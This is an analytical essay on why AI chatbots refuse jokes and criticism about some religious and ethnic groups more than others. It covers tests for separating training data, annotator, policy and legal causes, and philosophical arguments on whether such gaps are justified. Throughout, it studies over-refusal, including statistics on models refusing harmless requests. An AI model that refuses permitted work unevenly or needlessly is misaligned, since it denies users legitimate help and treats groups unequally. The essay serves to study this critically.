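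Companies do not always hold their models to a higher standard than their users. In January 2025, Meta's moderators were supposed to remove an unsupported claim that white people are more intelligent than Black people. Meta's internal chatbot standards, which Reuters described that August, allowed a paragraph arguing much the same thing, although Meta might have considered that paragraph supported.

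Wrongful deletions and wrongful refusals also have different consequences. When a platform wrongly deletes a post, it stops the user from reaching an audience with it, and the penalty can last. In May 2021, wrongful removals left strikes on users' accounts, which made their later posts harder to find, and the strikes stayed unless the users appealed. If a chatbot refuses to write a joke, the user can still write it or ask another chatbot. But a chatbot that refuses the same request from millions of people can deny all of them help with a legitimate task.

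A chatbot can also adapt to local law more easily than a social network can. Facebook preferred global rules because friends in different countries join the same conversations, and blocking a post in one country hides part of the conversation from some of them. A chatbot usually answers one person at a time, so country-specific limits like those OpenAI is planning would not cause this problem.

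## Telling the causes apart

A tester can look for the cause of a refusal gap by varying conditions one at a time and seeing when the gap changes, because each suspected cause should make it change under different conditions. The size of the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

| Suspected cause | Predicted pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data that makes the group's name a cue | The model refuses even harmless mentions of the group | No gap on neutral questions |
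| Annotators' norms | The gap follows the sensitivities of the countries where people labelled the data | Models labelled in very different countries have the same gap |
| Company policy | The gap shifts suddenly when rules change, and differs between companies | The gap stays the same after a rule change |
| Legal risk | The gap varies with the user's location, the language or the country concerned | The gap is the same everywhere |

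The tester should look for changes in the gap between groups, not just in the refusal rates. If a company relaxes its rules and its model refuses fewer jokes about every group but the gap stays the same, the rules clearly affect how often the model refuses, but they may not be why it treats groups differently.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 400 joke templates, once about Muslims and once about Christians, and then repeats the test under other conditions. All the results below are invented. With 400 templates, the gap in refusal rates between the two groups could change by about 7 percentage points from one condition to another by chance, so smaller changes mean little.

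| Condition | Refusals, Muslims | Refusals, Christians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes, standard conditions | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| Content filter switched off | 58% | 34% | 24 |
| User in Indonesia, not the United States | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Requests in Arabic | 57% | 33% | 24 |
| Just after the company relaxes its rule on religious jokes | 45% | 20% | 25 |
| Rival company with a different rule | 41% | 17% | 24 |
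| Neutral questions instead of jokes | 9% | 2% | 7 |
| Jokes about "people who fast for Ramadan" or "for Lent" | 46% | 33% | 13 |

Switching off the filter makes almost no difference, so the refusals come from the model. The user's location and language also make little difference, which suggests that the company does not apply separate restrictions in each country. Legal risk could still be a cause, because a company that fears prosecution in one country may restrict jokes everywhere.

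The policy change suddenly lowers both refusal rates by 15 points but leaves the gap between them unchanged. The rival has nearly the same gap under a different rule. Policy therefore seems to affect how many jokes the chatbot refuses, but not which group it protects more.

The last two rows fit the data explanation. The chatbot refuses neutral questions about Muslims more often, and the gap in refused jokes roughly halves when the jokes describe believers without naming their religion.

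To test the annotator explanation, the tester asks Americans and Indonesians to judge the jokes. Americans find 52% of the jokes about Muslims and 30% of those about Christians unacceptable, a gap of 22 points. Indonesians find 64% and 61% unacceptable, a gap of 3 points. If people in the United States labelled the company's data, this result also fits the annotator explanation.

### How two causes can leave the same trace

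Biased labels can turn a group's name into a cue, just as the data can. So they could also explain the results on neutral questions, even though few annotators would call a question about fasting harmful. Suppose that annotators label 60 of 100 training texts that mention Muslims as hateful. Every label may be correct, or only 40 of the texts may be hateful and the annotators may have wrongly labelled another 20.

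Either way, the model learns from 60 texts labelled harmful and 40 labelled harmless, so a tester who sees only the chatbot's replies may not be able to tell which version is true.

The company could test whether the original labels were biased by having new annotators carefully relabel the same texts and then retraining the model. The gap in refusals between groups should shrink if the labels were biased and change little if they were correct.

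Some real reward models, the programs that score replies during preference training, show the same ambiguity. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a test of ten publicly available reward models. Each scored every item in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model, "blacks" scored about as low as "killers". In another model from the same developer, "homosexuals" scored close to the bottom.

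The paper suggests that such words appeared too often in replies that raters had rejected. Raters may have rejected those replies because the replies attacked the groups, or because any mention of the groups made the raters uneasy. The scores would be low in either case. The reward models also seemed to keep some peculiarities of the language models they were built from, so the earlier training text may have contributed.

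### Comparisons between real models

Khorramrouz and Levy tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its adjustable filter off, and again with the filter set to block only content that was very likely to be unsafe. The shares of refusals, partial refusals and compliance did not change significantly, although every prompt was harmful. Ethiopians, Turks and Indians were among the nationalities with the most refusals under both settings. This suggests that the gaps between groups come from the model itself. However, the filter setting was lenient, and a stricter one might have added refusals.

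DeepSeek allows a similar comparison because anyone can run its model without the company's online service. Lipphardt and colleagues found that the online version hedged or evaded in 26.8% of replies, compared with 23.2% for the version on their own computers. (Their abstract states the opposite, but their detailed results show more hedging online.) Outright refusals were about equally rare, at 3.5% online and 4% offline. The service seems to add some hedging and evasion, but most of it comes from the model.

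Response times are a less reliable clue. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may filter some requests early, because refusals and evasive replies took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds for other replies. But the refusals and evasive replies were also 56% shorter, and a chatbot needs less time to write a shorter text. Comparing replies of the same length would be a better test for a filter.

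Tests from different locations give only weak support to the idea that legal risk causes refusals. Lipphardt and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash statements about German politics from three countries. It refused or hedged on more than 50% of the statements when they were sent from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. If German law were responsible, the rate should have been highest in Germany. The researchers did not repeat each request several times, so some of the variation may be chance. They also ran Qwen 2.5 on their own computers and told it where the user was, but this made no significant difference.

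#### What Grok adds

Kim and colleagues included Grok 4, which they describe as trained with less censorship, to help separate the effects of training data from those of safety training. Grok probably learned from much the same internet text as its rivals. If that text alone produced the differences in refusals, Grok should show them too, but it barely did in most categories.

The exception was jokes between Black and White people, where Grok's refusal rates in the two directions differed by 25 points, compared with 16.3 points for Claude. The experiment cannot show whether xAI trained Grok to be especially careful about racist jokes, or whether Grok learned such a strong association from its training text that light safety training was enough to produce refusals.

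The study's other experiment, in which models judged whether a joke-teller meant well, helps explain the small differences elsewhere. The table compares GPT-4o and Grok. The refusal columns show the difference in refusal rate, in percentage points, between the two directions of a joke. The malice columns show how much more malice the model inferred when someone in the second group told a joke to someone in the first than when the roles were reversed.

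| Pair | Refusals, GPT-4o | Refusals, Grok | Malice, GPT-4o | Malice, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor / wealthy | 58.8 | 3.8 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Disabled / able-bodied | 47.5 | 10.0 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Fat / skinny | 43.8 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Black / White | 43.8 | 25.0 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Grok's judgments of malice varied across groups at least as much as GPT-4o's, but its refusals varied much less. The models seem to have learned similar associations, which GPT-4o's safety training may have turned into refusals. The comparison is imperfect because Kim and colleagues used a different version of Grok 4 in each experiment. The same explanation may hold for religion, since refusal rates for jokes about Jews and jokes about atheists differed by 31.3 points for Claude and only 3.8 for Grok.

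#### Families of models

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* compared 21 open models and found that refusal patterns were more alike within a family than between families. Successive Llama models refused many harmless requests, while successive Qwen models refused few. The paper attributes this to developers' goals in later training, but models in the same family may also share much of their early training data. The difference in refusals was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07) because the audit covered too few generations.

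The same audit has better evidence that group names act as cues. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts mentioning Jews and 11.5% of those mentioning Latinos, its highest rates for any group. The earlier Llama 3 8B refused to answer a message expressing pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. A law or company rule against answering such a message seems very unlikely, so the model more likely learned from its training examples or their labels to treat the subject as suspect.

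### Experiments that change the training

Retraining a model is the most direct way to test a suspected cause, because the researcher can change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), using a public dataset from Anthropic. It contains conversations in which paid workers compared two replies from a model, judging some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness part.

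The researchers trained three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. They used the helpfulness part alone, then the full dataset, then the full dataset without any conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. That last step removed about 4% of the training examples. The table shows how often each model refused safe requests:

| Model | Helpfulness part only | Full dataset | Identity terms removed |
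|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% |

The researchers also inserted each identity term into the same 50 prompts about discrimination. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those containing "young" and 20% of those containing "older". The researchers added no written policy, content filter or legal restriction. Training examples and workers' choices can therefore produce large gaps without any of the other suspected causes.

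Removing the identity terms lowered refusals for almost all the groups, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the gaps between groups narrowed. Part of the drop was a general loss of caution, since GPT-2's refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 61% to 49%. That is a proportional fall of 20%, but its refusals of safe requests fell by 31%, so the change reduced unnecessary refusals more than justified ones. OPT showed the same pattern, but Pythia did not.

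This experiment cannot separate the effect of the training conversations from the effect of the annotators' judgments. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed a conversation about Muslims, they also removed the annotator's judgment of it. Those judgments were personal, because Anthropic had given the annotators no explicit definition of harm. In a sample of about 4,200 conversations judged for harmlessness, 44.5% of the preferred replies failed to help without properly refusing, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The models therefore probably learned to give some confused replies as well as cautious ones.

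Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied the annotators instead. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, then trained copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Emotional awareness differed by 5.0 percentage points between copies trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives', and by 4.7 points between copies trained on White people's ratings and those trained on Black people's. Toxicity differed by 3.4 points between copies trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's.

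Annotators' backgrounds can therefore change a model's behaviour, but these effects are small compared with many refusal gaps. The researchers did not measure refusals or ask about religion, so their results show only that annotators' backgrounds could affect refusals. The results also give little support to the prediction that norms vary by country, since the analysis of the ratings included country but the significant effects reported were for gender, age, politics and ethnicity. A comparison of Germany with Pakistan might give a different result.

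Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. Some of that advantage may have come from having more training examples, since a majority vote turns several ratings into one.

The form of the example replies can also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on refusal statements, explanations of the reasons for refusing, or both. The models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests, whether the safety data contained 256 examples or 2,048. Two companies with the same policy and similar annotators could therefore have different refusal rates, so a difference between companies does not prove a difference in policy.

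No published experiment appears to have retrained a model to see how the gap in refusal rates between jokes about Muslims and jokes about Christians changes. A suitable experiment would train four copies of the same model: one on the original data, one with more harmless examples about Muslims, one with labels from new annotators, and one with both changes. If only the new labels narrowed the gap, the original annotators would be the likely cause.

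### What outsiders cannot find out

A user of a commercial chatbot can vary the request, the language, the location and sometimes the filter. If a gap in refusals persists through all these tests, its cause is probably in training, and an outsider can do little to trace it further. Khorramrouz and Levy point out that the training data and safety measures are not transparent even in open models.

Open models allow some closer inspection. Xue and colleagues compared how a retrained Llama 2 represented different requests internally. The harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless wording left over from harmful training examples than the harmless requests it answered were. A researcher could use the same method to check whether a refused joke about Muslims resembles hateful training examples about Muslims, but would need the training examples as well as the model.

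The cause of a sudden shift in the gap is also hard to identify from its timing. A company may introduce a new policy, new training data and a new model on the same day, and any of them could have caused the shift. It may also change its instructions to annotators without announcing it, so outsiders would see a shift with no apparent cause.

To find out why a particular chatbot refuses requests about some groups more often than others, an investigator would need to know how many training examples about each group the company had labelled harmful. The investigator would also need a sample of those examples for new annotators to judge, and the dates and text of the instructions given to the original annotators. Saved copies of the model from each stage of training would be especially useful, because running the same matched prompts on each copy would show when the gap in refusals appeared,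 even if the company did not know why.

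## Judging whether a difference is justified

Whether a refusal gap is justified, whatever its cause, depends on what rules about insulting speech should achieve. Philosophers and legal scholars have developed four main positions, mostly in debates about hate speech laws and the cartoons of Muhammad that the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published in 2005. Their arguments need some adjustment for chatbots, because a company whose chatbot refuses to write a joke is not punishing anyone for telling it.

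### The same rules for every group

Under the American constitutional principle of *viewpoint neutrality*, the government may not punish people for the positions they take. According to *Content Under Pressure* (2022), a law review article, governments can often restrict speech by subject as long as they don't take sides. By analogy, a chatbot that refused to discuss religion at all would be restricting a subject, while one that agreed to praise a religion but refused to criticise it would be restricting a viewpoint.

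Robert Post, an American constitutional scholar, bases his defence of this principle on democracy. People have reason to accept laws they dislike if they were free to argue against them. When a state bans blasphemy, it takes that freedom from people who don't believe in the religion, which gives them less reason to obey its laws. Danchin's *Defaming Muhammad* (2010) quotes Post's assessment of the Danish cartoons against other countries' hate speech laws. Post thought the cartoons fell well short of hate speech because they did not threaten anyone, call for discrimination or violence, or portray Muslims as lacking human dignity. In his view, they may have exaggerated and stereotyped, as most ideas do.

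Another argument for neutrality is practical. Hot Air's *Calling hate speech often invites censorship* (2018) claims that rules against particular viewpoints reflect majority pressure, so they generally silence minorities and dissenters. The civil liberties lawyer Nadine Strossen has long argued that more speech is the better answer to hateful speech.

Post's argument is weaker against a company than against a state, because a company does not pass laws that people must obey. But it still has some force. If all the main chatbots refused to criticise one religion, they could distort public debate about it.

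People can object to refusal gaps by appealing only to neutrality between groups, which is a weaker principle than viewpoint neutrality. A chatbot that will call any group admirable but refuses to call any group vermin is neutral between groups, though not between viewpoints. Most of the AI companies' published policies aim at neutrality between groups.

The main objection to identical treatment is that it can have very unequal effects. Suppose a town has 10 people in group A and 990 in group B, and each person writes one insult a year about a randomly chosen member of the other group. Each member of A would receive an average of 99 insults a year, while each member of B would receive an average of one every 99 years. If a rule stopped half of all insults, members of A would still receive about 50 each per year.

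Defenders of equal rules can reply that a general rule can cover such effects. The rule "Refuse insults that are helping to drive people out of their jobs or homes" names no group, but it will protect some groups more than others because their situations differ. A strict supporter of neutrality would answer that somebody has to decide which facts about a group's situation count, and may favour the groups they like. That risk is real, but it also exists with any rule that contains a word like "demeaning".

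### More protection for subordinated groups

Mari Matsuda, an American law professor, rejected treating all groups identically in a 1989 article, "Public Response to Racist Speech". She proposed that the law punish racist speech when its message is that a race is inferior, its target is a historically oppressed group, and it is persecutory, hateful and degrading.

The second condition deliberately makes the law treat groups unequally. A Black speaker who expressed hatred of white people would not break the law, because Matsuda saw racism as a way of keeping a group in a lower position and not just as dislike of a race. She added that a group would lose this latitude if it became equal or dominant, so her rule does not permanently favour any group.

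The idea that comedians should not "punch down" is similar but broader. It applies to jokes about poor and disabled people as well as races, and it can count against mild jokes as well as degrading ones. Its defenders argue that a joke mocking a weak group adds to burdens its members cannot easily escape, while a joke about a powerful group does little damage and may do some good. The AI models in the joke tests behaved roughly as if they followed this rule, though no company appears to have published it as a policy.

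Both views require deciding which groups are subordinated, which is difficult, especially when a product has users all over the world. Christians are the majority in the United States but a small and endangered minority in Pakistan. A poor white man may have less power than a wealthy Muslim. A minority can also rule a country, as white South Africans did under apartheid.

A supporter of Matsuda could reply that a chatbot should consider the context, such as where the user plans to publish the text, but the chatbot often won't know this. It could then give each group the protection it would need in the place where it is most vulnerable. Since nearly every large religion is a vulnerable minority somewhere, the chatbot would end up refusing degrading attacks on Christians as well as on Muslims, which is close to what a supporter of equal rules might want.

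Extra protection can also be condescending. If a chatbot treats Muslims as too fragile for a joke about a wedding, it excludes them from ordinary humour.

### Protecting people but not their beliefs

In *Dignity and Defamation*, a set of lectures from 2009, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron looks for a line between attacks on people and attacks on what they believe. He argues that everyone needs some assurance that they can go about ordinary life without facing abuse, discrimination or violence. A society gives people this assurance partly through what they see around them. People undermine it when they put up posters or hand out leaflets saying that members of a group do not deserve equal citizenship, so Waldron thinks the law may ban such material. He says the main aim of these bans is to protect the public commitment to equal standing, and he does not try to prove that they reduce discrimination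 or violence.

Waldron describes three ways of defaming a group, which could also help a developer write rules for a model:

| Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| A damaging claim of fact | All Muslims are terrorists |
| A degrading comparison | Posters showing Black Britons as apes |
| A notice of exclusion | A hotel sign reading "Christians only" |

The lectures distinguish sharply between these attacks and offence. They argue that the law should protect Muslims from the claim that they are all terrorists, but should not protect Muhammad, the Quran or the Muslim idea of God, however much an attack on them hurts believers. In *The Harm in Hate Speech*, a book based on the lectures, Waldron (2012) therefore holds that a newspaper cartoon depicting a religious leader as a terrorist causes offence and should not be restricted by law.

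*Offence and Defence* (2012), a post on the law blog Double Aspect, challenges this line. It argues that someone who calls a belief absurd and irrational also suggests that the people who hold it are irrational, and so less fit to be citizens. On this view, the insult resembles a claim that one race has a lower IQ than others, which Waldron would presumably call hate speech. The post's best example is that opponents of Catholics once claimed to object only to the doctrine of the Pope's supremacy, but used it to argue that Catholics were loyal to a foreign ruler.

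The comparison with IQ is not quite convincing, because sensible people often hold one or two absurd beliefs, while a claim about a race's intelligence is a judgment on everything its members think. The Catholic example is stronger, because it shows how a writer can use a doctrine as a pretext. It also suggests that a chatbot can tell criticism of a doctrine from an attack on its believers by looking at a text's conclusion as well as its subject. "The Pope has no special authority" attacks a doctrine, while "Catholics obey the Pope, so they should not hold public office" attacks the standing of Catholics.

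Waldron admits that the distinction is delicate, since a person who reads a vicious leaflet will feel fear, shame and offence at once. The blog Double Aspect says he would allow the speech in doubtful cases, but objects that people will avoid saying lawful things if they can't tell where the line is. The risk is smaller for chatbot users, who face only a refusal, but a model trained to avoid trouble could become overcautious in the same way.

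Waldron also answers the claim that such rules end up silencing minorities. He points out that in many democracies majorities have passed hate speech laws to protect minorities, not themselves. He dismisses the reply that bigots are the real minority, comparing it to calling drunk-driving laws an attack on the minority who drive drunk. He thinks the loss of legitimacy would be tiny if the law had enough safeguards and covered only settled questions, such as whether one race is inferior to another. *Hatred, Dignity, and Freedom of Expression*, a critical book chapter, replies that the laws he favours demean any country that adopts them. That objection is about what a state owes its citizens, so it has less force against a company's choice of what its product will write.

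Waldron's argument concerns published material that becomes a lasting part of people's surroundings, which limits how far it supports refusals by a chatbot, whose reply goes to one user. It gives a stronger reason to refuse a request for a poster than one for a private joke, although the user may publish either. It is also unclear how much the argument protects majorities. In his lectures, Waldron describes the assurance as something society offers to all its members, but *The Harm in Hate-Speech Laws*, a critical review, quotes his definition of hate speech as publications that vilify "the members of minority groups".

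### When an attack on the sacred injures the believer

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood thought that both sides in the dispute over cartoons of Muhammad had misunderstood what offended many Muslims. In *Religious Reason and Secular Affect* (2009), she argued that the injury came mainly from their intimate relationship with Muhammad, rather than from the breaking of a ban on pictures. Devout Muslims try to imitate how he dressed, ate, spoke and slept, and the relationship they develop this way becomes part of who they are. An older man she interviewed in Cairo said he would have felt less wounded if the cartoons had mocked his own parents.

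Mahmood argues against treating religion as a list of statements that a person chooses to accept and could drop. If that is right, the line between people and their beliefs looks less neutral. Mahmood traces this line to Protestant Christianity, which emphasised inner belief and treated religious objects and images as mere symbols.

Mahmood quotes a different argument from the British sociologist Tariq Modood. Modood argues that a cartoon of Moses as a crooked financier would be a comment on Jews rather than on one man, and that the Danish cartoons were likewise about Muslims in general. Europeans first marked out Jews by their religion and later treated them as a race. Modood believes something similar is happening to Muslims, so that they can face racism as Muslims and not only as Asians or Arabs.

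Modood's argument does not depend on Mahmood's account of devotion, and it is compatible with Waldron's basic principle that the law should protect people, not prophets. Modood and Waldron disagree about whether drawing Muhammad as a terrorist is a comment on living Muslims. In *Liquid Racism and the Danish Prophet Muhammad Cartoons*, Weaver (2010) argues that the cartoons have several meanings at once, which would explain why careful people reach different answers.

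*More on Islamophobia question* (2010), a blog post, offers a good reply to both Mahmood and Modood. It concedes that people typically do not choose their religion and that some hostility to Islam is close to racism, but points out that racism is generally not based on objections to a doctrine or code of conduct. Islam contains ideas, and people in a democracy may reject them. Mahmood also quotes a reply from Post, who wrote that some of the cartoons commented on "real and pressing issues" such as violence and the treatment of women.

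A rule based on believers' attachment would also be hard to apply fairly. A Hindu may love Krishna, and a Christian may love Jesus, as deeply as a Muslim loves Muhammad. In one early test, ChatGPT joked about Krishna but refused to joke about Jesus or Muhammad, so it did not protect attachment consistently. Believers in the same religion may differ in how attached they are. The writer Tariq Ali, whom Mahmood criticises, thought most believers were probably unaffected by the cartoons.

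Mahmood hoped for a change in the ethical habits of the majority in Europe, not a ban. She argued that law would turn this kind of injury into something else, and that courts concerned with public order tend to favour the majority's religion. Her evidence includes the European Court of Human Rights, which used similar reasoning to protect Christians in Austria and Muslims in Turkey. A chatbot could help change those habits by explaining why a picture would hurt some people and letting the user decide, whereas a refusal that applies to every user is much closer to a law.

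Building on Mahmood's work, Danchin argues that no defence of free speech will convince every rational person whatever their values, so each side should appeal to values the other already holds. A developer could try this when explaining its rules. For example, a devout Muslim may want to be free to write that Jesus was not the son of God, which some Christians would find blasphemous. That gives the Muslim a reason, from within Islam, to accept a rule that lets others criticise Islamic doctrine.

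### Five questions to ask about a rule

These positions will not agree on every case, but they suggest a test for whether a gap is a principled difference. A developer, or someone outside the company, can ask these questions in order:

1. Can the developer state the rule without naming a group?
2. Are the facts it relies on true?
3. Does it track harm, and not only anger?
4. Would the developer keep the rule if a different group became powerful?
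5. Does the rule avoid giving a veto to people who threaten violence?

If the answer to any question is no, the rule does not justify the gap.

The first question identifies plain favouritism, such as "do not mock Islam". Applying it takes some common sense, because a rule like "do not mock any religion whose followers fast during Ramadan" names no group but fits only one. A genuine rule is based on a reason that could apply to other groups.

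Answering the second question requires evidence. If a developer says that a stereotype is currently inspiring attacks, it should be able to point to the attacks. A high share of hateful examples in its training data is not enough, because the developer may have sought out those examples.

Anger is the easiest reaction to measure, since it produces complaints and headlines. Harm includes losing a job, facing threats, or living among people who think you unfit for equal citizenship. The kind of grief Mahmood describes isn't clearly anger or harm, so the answer to the third question depends partly on which of the four positions one accepts.

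To answer the fourth question, the developer imagines applying the same rule in a place where the groups' positions are reversed. A rule to protect whichever group is being driven from its homes passes this test, because it would protect Muslims in one country and Christians in another. A rule that protected Muslims in Pakistan because they are a minority in America would fail.

The fifth question is necessary because a bad rule can pass the other four. The rule "Refuse anything likely to get someone killed" names no group, may rely on true facts, and is meant to prevent a real harm. A developer might also keep it whichever group was powerful. But if the danger comes from people who would attack the author, the rule rewards violence. Refusing a text to protect the group it describes from attack does not raise this problem. A company that faces a specific threat to its staff may have to stop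 producing some content for a while, but it should call that a security measure and end it when the threat passes.

A rule can pass all five questions and still not explain what a model does, especially if the company thought of it after discovering the gap. One way to check is to test the rule's other predictions. If a company says that its model protects small religions from attack, the model should protect Taoists. But the models in the hostile-request tests refused attacks on Taoists least often of the ten religious groups.

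### Five cases

None of these writers was discussing chatbots, so the table shows what their arguments seem to imply. "Both" means both versions of the request.

| Case | Equal rules | Subordinated groups first | People, not beliefs | Injury to believers counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild joke about Muslims / Christians | Write both | Write both, unless even mild jokes punch down | Write both | Write both |
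| Mocking picture of Muhammad / Jesus | Draw both | Depends on whether it degrades Muslims | Draw both | Hold back wherever believers have a deep attachment |
| Criticism of a doctrine | Write it for every religion | Write it | Write it | Write it, without mocking sacred figures |
| Holocaust denial | Same rule for all well-documented atrocities | Refuse | Refuse if it defames Jews living today | Refuse if it attacks Jews as a group |
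| Degrading stereotype about a small / dominant group | Same answer for both | Refuse only for the subordinated group | Refuse if it denies people equal standing | Refuse if it treats a religious group as a race |

**A mild joke about Muslims and about Christians.** Suppose a joke about a hungry wedding guest has two versions, one in which the guest is fasting for Ramadan and one in which the guest is fasting for Lent. Matsuda's definition covers neither version, because neither is hateful or degrading, and Modood's concern is with attacks on Muslims. Only a strict rule against punching down might treat the two differently. A developer could state that rule as "refuse jokes about groups that face hostility". The rule passes the first two questions but fails the third, since it is hard to see how a joke about a hungry guest would harm anyone. A refusal gap on jokes this gentle is very hard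 to justify.

A request for an image of Muhammad differs in meaning from an identically worded request for an image of Jesus. Christians have painted Jesus for centuries, while many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad. Not all Muslims object, and Mahmood reports Ali's point that Islamic manuscripts contain many pictures of him. *The Muhammad Cartoons and Multicultural Democracies* separates three issues that the Danish cartoons combined: depicting Muhammad at all, attacking Islam, and attacking Muslims as a group. A respectful portrait for an art history lesson raises only the first issue, while a picture of Muhammad with a bomb may raise all three.

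A developer could adopt the rule "do not draw a religious figure whose followers widely object to pictures of him". The rule passes the first question, and it would also cover the founder of the Bahá'í faith, whom Bahá'ís do not want depicted. If a model refuses to draw Muhammad but draws the Bahá'í founder, its developer is not following that rule.

The judgment depends on the third question. McNaron, who defends publication of the Danish cartoons, quotes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that no religion may "legislate what can or cannot be drawn". Someone who accepts Mahmood's account of the injury can reply that a private company may choose to be considerate without making a law. Consideration seems a better reason for telling the user about the objection than for refusing outright, particularly when the user has an educational purpose or is a Muslim who does not share the objection.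 If the picture portrays Muslims in general as terrorists, a developer can refuse it for the same reason it would refuse one that portrayed Christians that way. If the company's real reason is fear of an attack, the rule fails the fifth question, even if the company gives a more polite reason.

All four positions allow criticism of a doctrine, such as an essay against the Trinity or against the Muslim belief that the Quran is the word of God. Mahmood wanted people to understand an injury, not to stop arguing about theology. A model that writes one of these essays and refuses the other is probably responding to expected anger, so the difference fails the third question. The positions diverge when an essay is about the believers. Supporters of the second and third positions would have reason to refuse an essay concluding that people who believe in the Trinity should not be allowed to vote.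 A strict defender of viewpoint neutrality might allow that essay too, so that others could answer it.

A request to deny the Holocaust has no natural equivalent for most religions, so the fairest comparison is with requests to deny other well-documented atrocities. A developer can justify refusing with a rule that names no group, such as "Do not write propaganda presenting a well-documented atrocity as a hoax." This rule relies on facts that historians have established. It also addresses a harm, because denial usually involves accusing survivors and their families of lying. The rule would apply equally to denial of the genocide in Rwanda.

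Strict supporters of free speech would not let a government punish genocide denial, but they can consistently allow a company to refuse to write falsehoods. Justifying a stricter rule for Holocaust denial than for denial of other genocides would require evidence that Holocaust denial is more closely linked to hatred in the country concerned, which is the kind of evidence the European Court of Human Rights looked for. Under any of the four positions, a model should explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong, because teachers and students need to know.

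The positions differ most when the same stereotype is applied to a small group and a dominant one. Suppose a user in Britain asks for a joke that Roma people are too lazy to employ, and then for the same joke about English people. A supporter of equal rules would want the same answer to both requests. Matsuda's approach supports refusing only the first. Waldron's argument would probably support this too, since an English person in England who reads the joke has little reason to fear for their place in society.

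The test allows a difference here if the facts support it. The rule "refuse stereotypes that employers or landlords are using to turn people away" names no group and is based on harm. It would protect English people in any country where employers turned them away because they thought them lazy. The developer would need evidence that employers treat Roma this way, and should be ready to drop the extra protection if they stopped. A group's small size is not enough to justify extra protection. The example of the town with 1,000 people showed that members of a small group can receive far more insults each, but only if outsiders write about them.

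A supporter of equal rules could accept all this and still prefer to refuse both jokes. Refusing both would avoid ranking groups by how badly people treat them, but it would also mean refusing some jokes that do little harm.

### Refusing more for everyone or less for everyone

A developer can close an unjustified gap by refusing more requests about the less protected group or fewer about the more protected one. In the early joke comparisons, Copilot and Grok both treated religions equally, Copilot by joking about none of them and Grok by joking about all of them.

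Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for jokes about each of two groups. For each group, 9,000 of the requests are harmless and 1,000 ask for something degrading. The chatbot cannot always tell which is which. It refuses 50% of the harmless requests about group A and 95% of the degrading ones. For group B, it refuses 20% and 80%. The table shows the mistakes it would make under each policy:

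| Policy | Harmless jokes refused, A | Harmless jokes refused, B | Degrading jokes written, A | Degrading jokes written, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap | 4,500 | 1,800 | 50 | 200 |
| Refuse more, treating B like A | 4,500 | 4,500 | 50 | 50 |
| Refuse less, treating A like B | 1,800 | 1,800 | 200 | 200 |

Refusing more requests about B prevents 150 degrading jokes but also blocks another 2,700 harmless ones. Refusing fewer requests about A has the opposite effect. In both cases, there are 18 harmless jokes for each degrading one. A developer should refuse more if it thinks a degrading joke does more damage than 18 wrongful refusals, and refuse less if it thinks the joke does less damage.

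A degrading joke may do more harm to one group than to the other. Suppose one about A does as much harm as 30 wrongful refusals, and one about B as much as 10. Keeping the gap then produces the least total harm of the three policies. This is the strongest argument for unequal treatment, but it depends on both numbers being roughly right. People who want harmless jokes about A would also still get two and a half times as many refusals as people who want them about B.

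The choice would be easier if the model could better distinguish harmless jokes from degrading ones. If it refused 5% of harmless requests and 95% of degrading ones about both groups, it would refuse only 450 harmless jokes about each and write 50 degrading ones. A developer can get closer to this by having the model write more of the gentle jokes about Muslims that models now refuse, and refuse more of the attacks on Taoists, atheists and Christians that models now write. The choice remains hard for requests between these extremes, such as a joke that relies on a mild stereotype.

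When a company makes its model refuse more requests, users with a legitimate purpose lose help. For most of them this matters little, since they can write a joke themselves. It matters more to people who need to criticise a religion, such as a woman who has left a strict community and wants help writing about it. She is also more likely than other users to ask for the sort of text that a cautious model refuses.

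When a company makes its chatbot refuse less, the extra insults harm the people they describe, who did not use the chatbot and had no say in the decision. Matsuda described tolerance of hate speech as a burden on those least able to bear it, and the town example shows how heavy that burden can be for a small group even when everyone follows the same rule.

A company that considers only its own interests will tend to refuse too much, because a user who is refused a joke usually goes away, while an offensive joke can end up in a newspaper.
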